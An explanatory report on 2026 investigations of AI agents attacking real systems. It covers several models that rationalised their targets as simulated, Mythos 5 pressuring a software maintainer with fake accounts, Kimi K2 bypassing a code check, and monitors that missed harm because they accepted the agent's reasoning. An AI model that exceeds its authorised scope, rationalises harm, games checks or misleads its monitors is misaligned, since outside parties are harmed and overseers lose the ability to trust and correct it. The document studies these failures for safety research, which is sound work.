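Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, used both methods and reached a harsher conclusion. It found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. In August, Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in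 transcripts its first scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as severe.

The two accounts use the models' beliefs at different points in the run. The prompt initially led the models to believe that nothing they did could hurt anyone, so any policy would pass an ex-ante test based on that belief. The September assessment addresses the interim question of what each model's evidence supported by the time it acted. Both accounts give the same ex-post facts.

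### Testing Mythos 5's professed belief

To check whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet, Anthropic showed separate instances of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the pieces to be real. In its reasoning during the run, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real about 1% of the time, described it as part of the simulation 72% of the time, and ignored the question the remaining 27%.

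The gap probably overstates the bias. The separate instances were asked directly, whereas a model busy with a task may not comment on something it would recognise if asked. They also judged each piece of evidence without the preceding context, including the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. Given that statement, one could reasonably judge some realistic evidence to be simulated. Reading almost everything that way over a long run is much harder to justify. For example, when real security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

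Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 of roughly 1,880, this share had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package. Most of the evidence indicated that its actions could affect real systems, so the fall suggests that the model's stated belief was shifting to fit a plan it had already chosen. The share then jumped to about 40% after the system condensed the earlier transcript into a summary, although nothing in the outside world had changed.

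The answers also varied with the stated audience. When the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, 27% of answers acknowledged possible harm, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic does not consider this effect large. It also found that the model often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?", so no single answer establishes what the model believed.

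In some answers Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of real harm, such as 10%. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model dropped this doubt and claimed certainty in 56% of cases, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to between 1% and 2%, without new evidence, when Anthropic pointed out that the estimate conflicted with continuing. A chance constraint of 2% would forbid publishing the package under the first estimate but permit it under the second.

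### Changing the evidence

Anthropic also tested whether the model's stated belief guided its actions. It added evidence to the transcript that the internet was either real or simulated, then reran Mythos 5 from that point. The table gives the results for reruns that started just before the model committed to publishing the package.

| Evidence added | Reasoning says the target may be real | Replays with actions outside the test environment |
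|---|---|---|
| None | About 11% | About 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | About 45% |
| Signs of the real internet | 88% | About 45% |

The added signs greatly changed what the model wrote but hardly changed its behaviour. In one replay it described the package registry as either real or "a very complete simulation", and said it was going ahead regardless. This comparison is better evidence against the excuse than the 79% figure, because it tests whether the model's stated belief affected what it did.

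When Anthropic inserted a line identifying the host as live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route in replays, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do it. The model may therefore have had a rule against attacking real systems that applied only when it was nearly certain a system was real. Such a rule would still be reckless, because it permits attacks on targets that are probably real. Under a limit on expected harm, by contrast, the worse the possible harm, the smaller the probability needed to forbid the action.

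The model's own recent activity seems to have caused some of its persistence. In replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% when one of its own turns came in between, and 40% when three did.

The replays also have limits. They keep the harmful actions the model had already taken, so it may continue a pattern it would not have started. Edited transcripts and simulated replies from outside systems also can't reproduce the original conditions exactly.

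### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also used two tools to look for signs that the model's internal activity conflicted with what it wrote. A natural language autoencoder produces a written description of that activity, and the template lens measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word.

Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated a real environment in 44, or 19%. The template lens found activity associated with words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the autoencoder's descriptions can contain fabrications, and the difference found with the template lens is small. Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own.

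A third result is even harder to interpret. In 103 of 2,430 answers that described the model's actions as harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly indicated rationalisation. One of its descriptions was that the model was building a justification for continuing, but this may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that it could continue.

Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than the replays or the internal evidence, because researchers have more experience with the first two. But both depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately, which is in dispute. Other language models also graded many of the results, and their errors could shift every percentage. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions in much the same way.

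### What each model got wrong

Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. The internal research model did so at length, after an automatic timer had shut down its practice target, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet. During these tests it took 31% of the evidence as a sign that its surroundings were real, while separate instances of the same model took 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Gathering evidence did not help much because the model interpreted it with the same bias.

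Later, the research model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped without prompting. It considered this consistent with improvement but warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Critics replied that three models in three different situations could not show which was better aligned.

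The September replays suggest that the model's decision to stop was lucky. It stopped within ten actions of the moment of recognition in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each later set of ten actions, half of the replays would have stopped within about 120 actions. If the same bias affected every decision, the attack might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Judging the model only by the one recorded run would therefore give it too much credit.

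Unlike Mythos 5, this model seems to have acted on its belief. It stopped in every replay when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and in none when Anthropic used a statement that the internet was simulated. When its instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

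In the fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task after accidentally making its own target unreachable. A fault in the test software prevented the abort, and seven later attempts also failed. The model had no working fallback, like an agent whose shield blocks every action, and it went on to attack outside systems.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its reasoning correctly described the target as a real company, but assumed that the organisers had included the company in the exercise. The model questioned this assumption in only 1.5% of replays. Anthropic found that further evidence that the company was real made little difference, as the model engaged with the company's system in 67% of replays with this evidence and 69% without it. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of that engagement was reading without altering anything,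 while a direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

However, Opus 4.7's own answers don't justify the attack. When Anthropic asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 25% that it belonged to a real company unconnected with the exercise. It claimed to have authorisation in 75% of answers, but when then asked who had granted it, always conceded that it had none. That is almost a leading question, but the model could have checked the answer before it attacked.

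The next table shows whether each model stayed within a limit on the probability of attacking an outsider. The first two columns of results are for interim tests, and the last is for the ex-post test.

| Model | On the belief it stated | On the belief its evidence supported | On what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Fails when it admits a risk above the limit and continues | Fails | Fails |
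| Internal research model | Passes, since it attacks while it calls its targets simulated and stops when it recognises a real company | Fails | Fails |
| Opus 4.7 | Fails under any limit below 25%, going by its later answers | Fails | Fails |

Anthropic and its evaluation partner also relied on a false belief that the machines had no internet access. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand could have revealed the error. The prompts did not state which systems were in scope, so a clearer instruction might have prevented the attacks even with the connection open.

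### When a monitor accepts the agent's account

A monitor has to judge whether an action is harmful, which in these incidents depended on whether the target was real. If the monitor relies on the agent's reasoning to decide this, its harm estimate depends on the agent's belief, so an agent that wrongly puts the risk near zero will pass.

Anthropic tested an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the activity as part of a simulation. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

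Suppose an agent misjudges one dangerous situation in ten, and a monitor that examines the evidence for itself also misses one in ten. If their errors are independent, both miss one dangerous situation in a hundred. If the monitor adopts the agent's judgement instead, both miss one in ten, and the monitor gives no protection against that kind of error.

Removing the reasoning from every transcript would also cause the monitor to miss an incident. It caught the internal research model only because the model wrote about the harm it had done, and it raised no alarm when given only the model's commands and their results. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and reviewing every transcript that either run flags, would have caught all three incidents in these tests, but it would also produce more false alarms.

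Other safeguards depend less on the agent's interpretation. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors, which look for attempts to leave the test environment, reliably caught the behaviour. One critic suggested that agents should be required to query a special server before any offensive action, and proceed only if it confirms that they are in a test environment. Mythos 5's response to the unambiguous statement suggests that this check might help. The check could still fail if an agent explained away the server's reply, or if the operators misconfigured the server too.

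### Mistake or misalignment

Researchers call this kind of inquiry model forensics. It tries to establish why a model took a harmful action, and in particular whether the model was mistaken or misaligned. Under a common definition, the model was mistaken if it did not realise it was causing harm, and misaligned if it knew it was violating the user's intent and proceeded anyway. The remedy depends on which it was, because requiring approval for destructive commands may be enough for a confused model, but a model deliberately evading control may look for a way around the requirement.

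Investigators start with the agent's written reasoning to find possible explanations, then test what each one predicts. In one case, the language model Kimi K2 Thinking was supposed to add an automatic check to a code library, but existing errors in the library blocked its work. In 13% of runs it disobeyed its instructions and bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which fits it being unwilling to do the work. It never advised others to leave the errors alone, so it had probably not misunderstood the task. When the researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after bypassing the check. They therefore found no sign that it was hiding this, though it might have recognised the test.

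Suspicious actions often turn out to have innocent explanations, which is a reason not to infer intent from harm alone. The researchers also warn that the same behaviour can fit many motives, and that a capable misaligned model would prefer situations where it could plausibly claim confusion.

Biased reasoning fits neither definition well. A model that talks itself into believing it is in a simulation may not know that it is causing harm, but its ignorance isn't an honest mistake either. Some critics therefore think that asking what the model "really" believed is the wrong approach. They argue that training rewards a model both for completing tasks and for reasoning that looks acceptable, and that concluding "this is only a simulation" lets it do both. Even a sincere belief could then be part of the problem, because the same training would produce similar beliefs whenever they were convenient.

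Anthropic's investigation partially supports this view. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes a simulation whenever it is unsure will usually be right during training. That assumption becomes badly calibrated when the model gains access to real systems. Anthropic found mild biased reasoning in about 2% to 4% of training episodes. If training were directly rewarding this reasoning, one would expect the rate to rise during training, but it did not. Anthropic found no definite root cause.

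It did find a likely way to reduce the problem. In some training exercises, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting this. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more exercises designed to teach such limits averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the final model. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the final model's training, and now calls that a mistake.

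### Attacks the model said would be harmful

A separate incident is stronger evidence against the excuse. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Mythos 5 and had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed and caused no real-world harm.

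AISI was more cautious at first than Anthropic had been. In its technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, AISI wrote that it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that its targets were real people.

The institute's researchers then recreated the test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In those situations the model fails the interim test on its own stated belief, whatever the evidence supported. It may not have considered the question without being asked, in which case it attacked without considering whether anyone would get hurt.

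Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic's simulations show why this advice is hard to apply. In a recreated exercise that could be solved only by going out of scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic therefore can't tell from these runs how often they would judge a real system to be simulated. The software that ran the exercise also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed environment.

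### Outside investigations

The main findings about the four Claude incidents come from the company that built the models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had proposed a more independent process on 28 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposals, under which AI companies would record incidents systematically and outside researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones.

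Investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved and how the agent's reasoning developed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agent deceived anyone, whether agents colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Records of the incident can't answer the last question, so METR wants investigators to be able to run the models in similar situations. To trace the causes, they would interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. More thorough investigations could remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. This could take weeks or months, though a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

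METR's first investigation after the proposals was much smaller. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation scored their work, whereas OpenAI had described an attempt to steal the answers.

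OpenAI could redact the report, although METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the report says so. Critics argue that such an investigation isn't truly independent, because the investigators need the company's goodwill to get access again.

Anthropic says that its agreement with METR will give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees who may share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

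In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of a broader question, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that this risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, under earlier terms that gave them less access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. As of 23 November, METR listed no report on the Claude incidents among its published updates.
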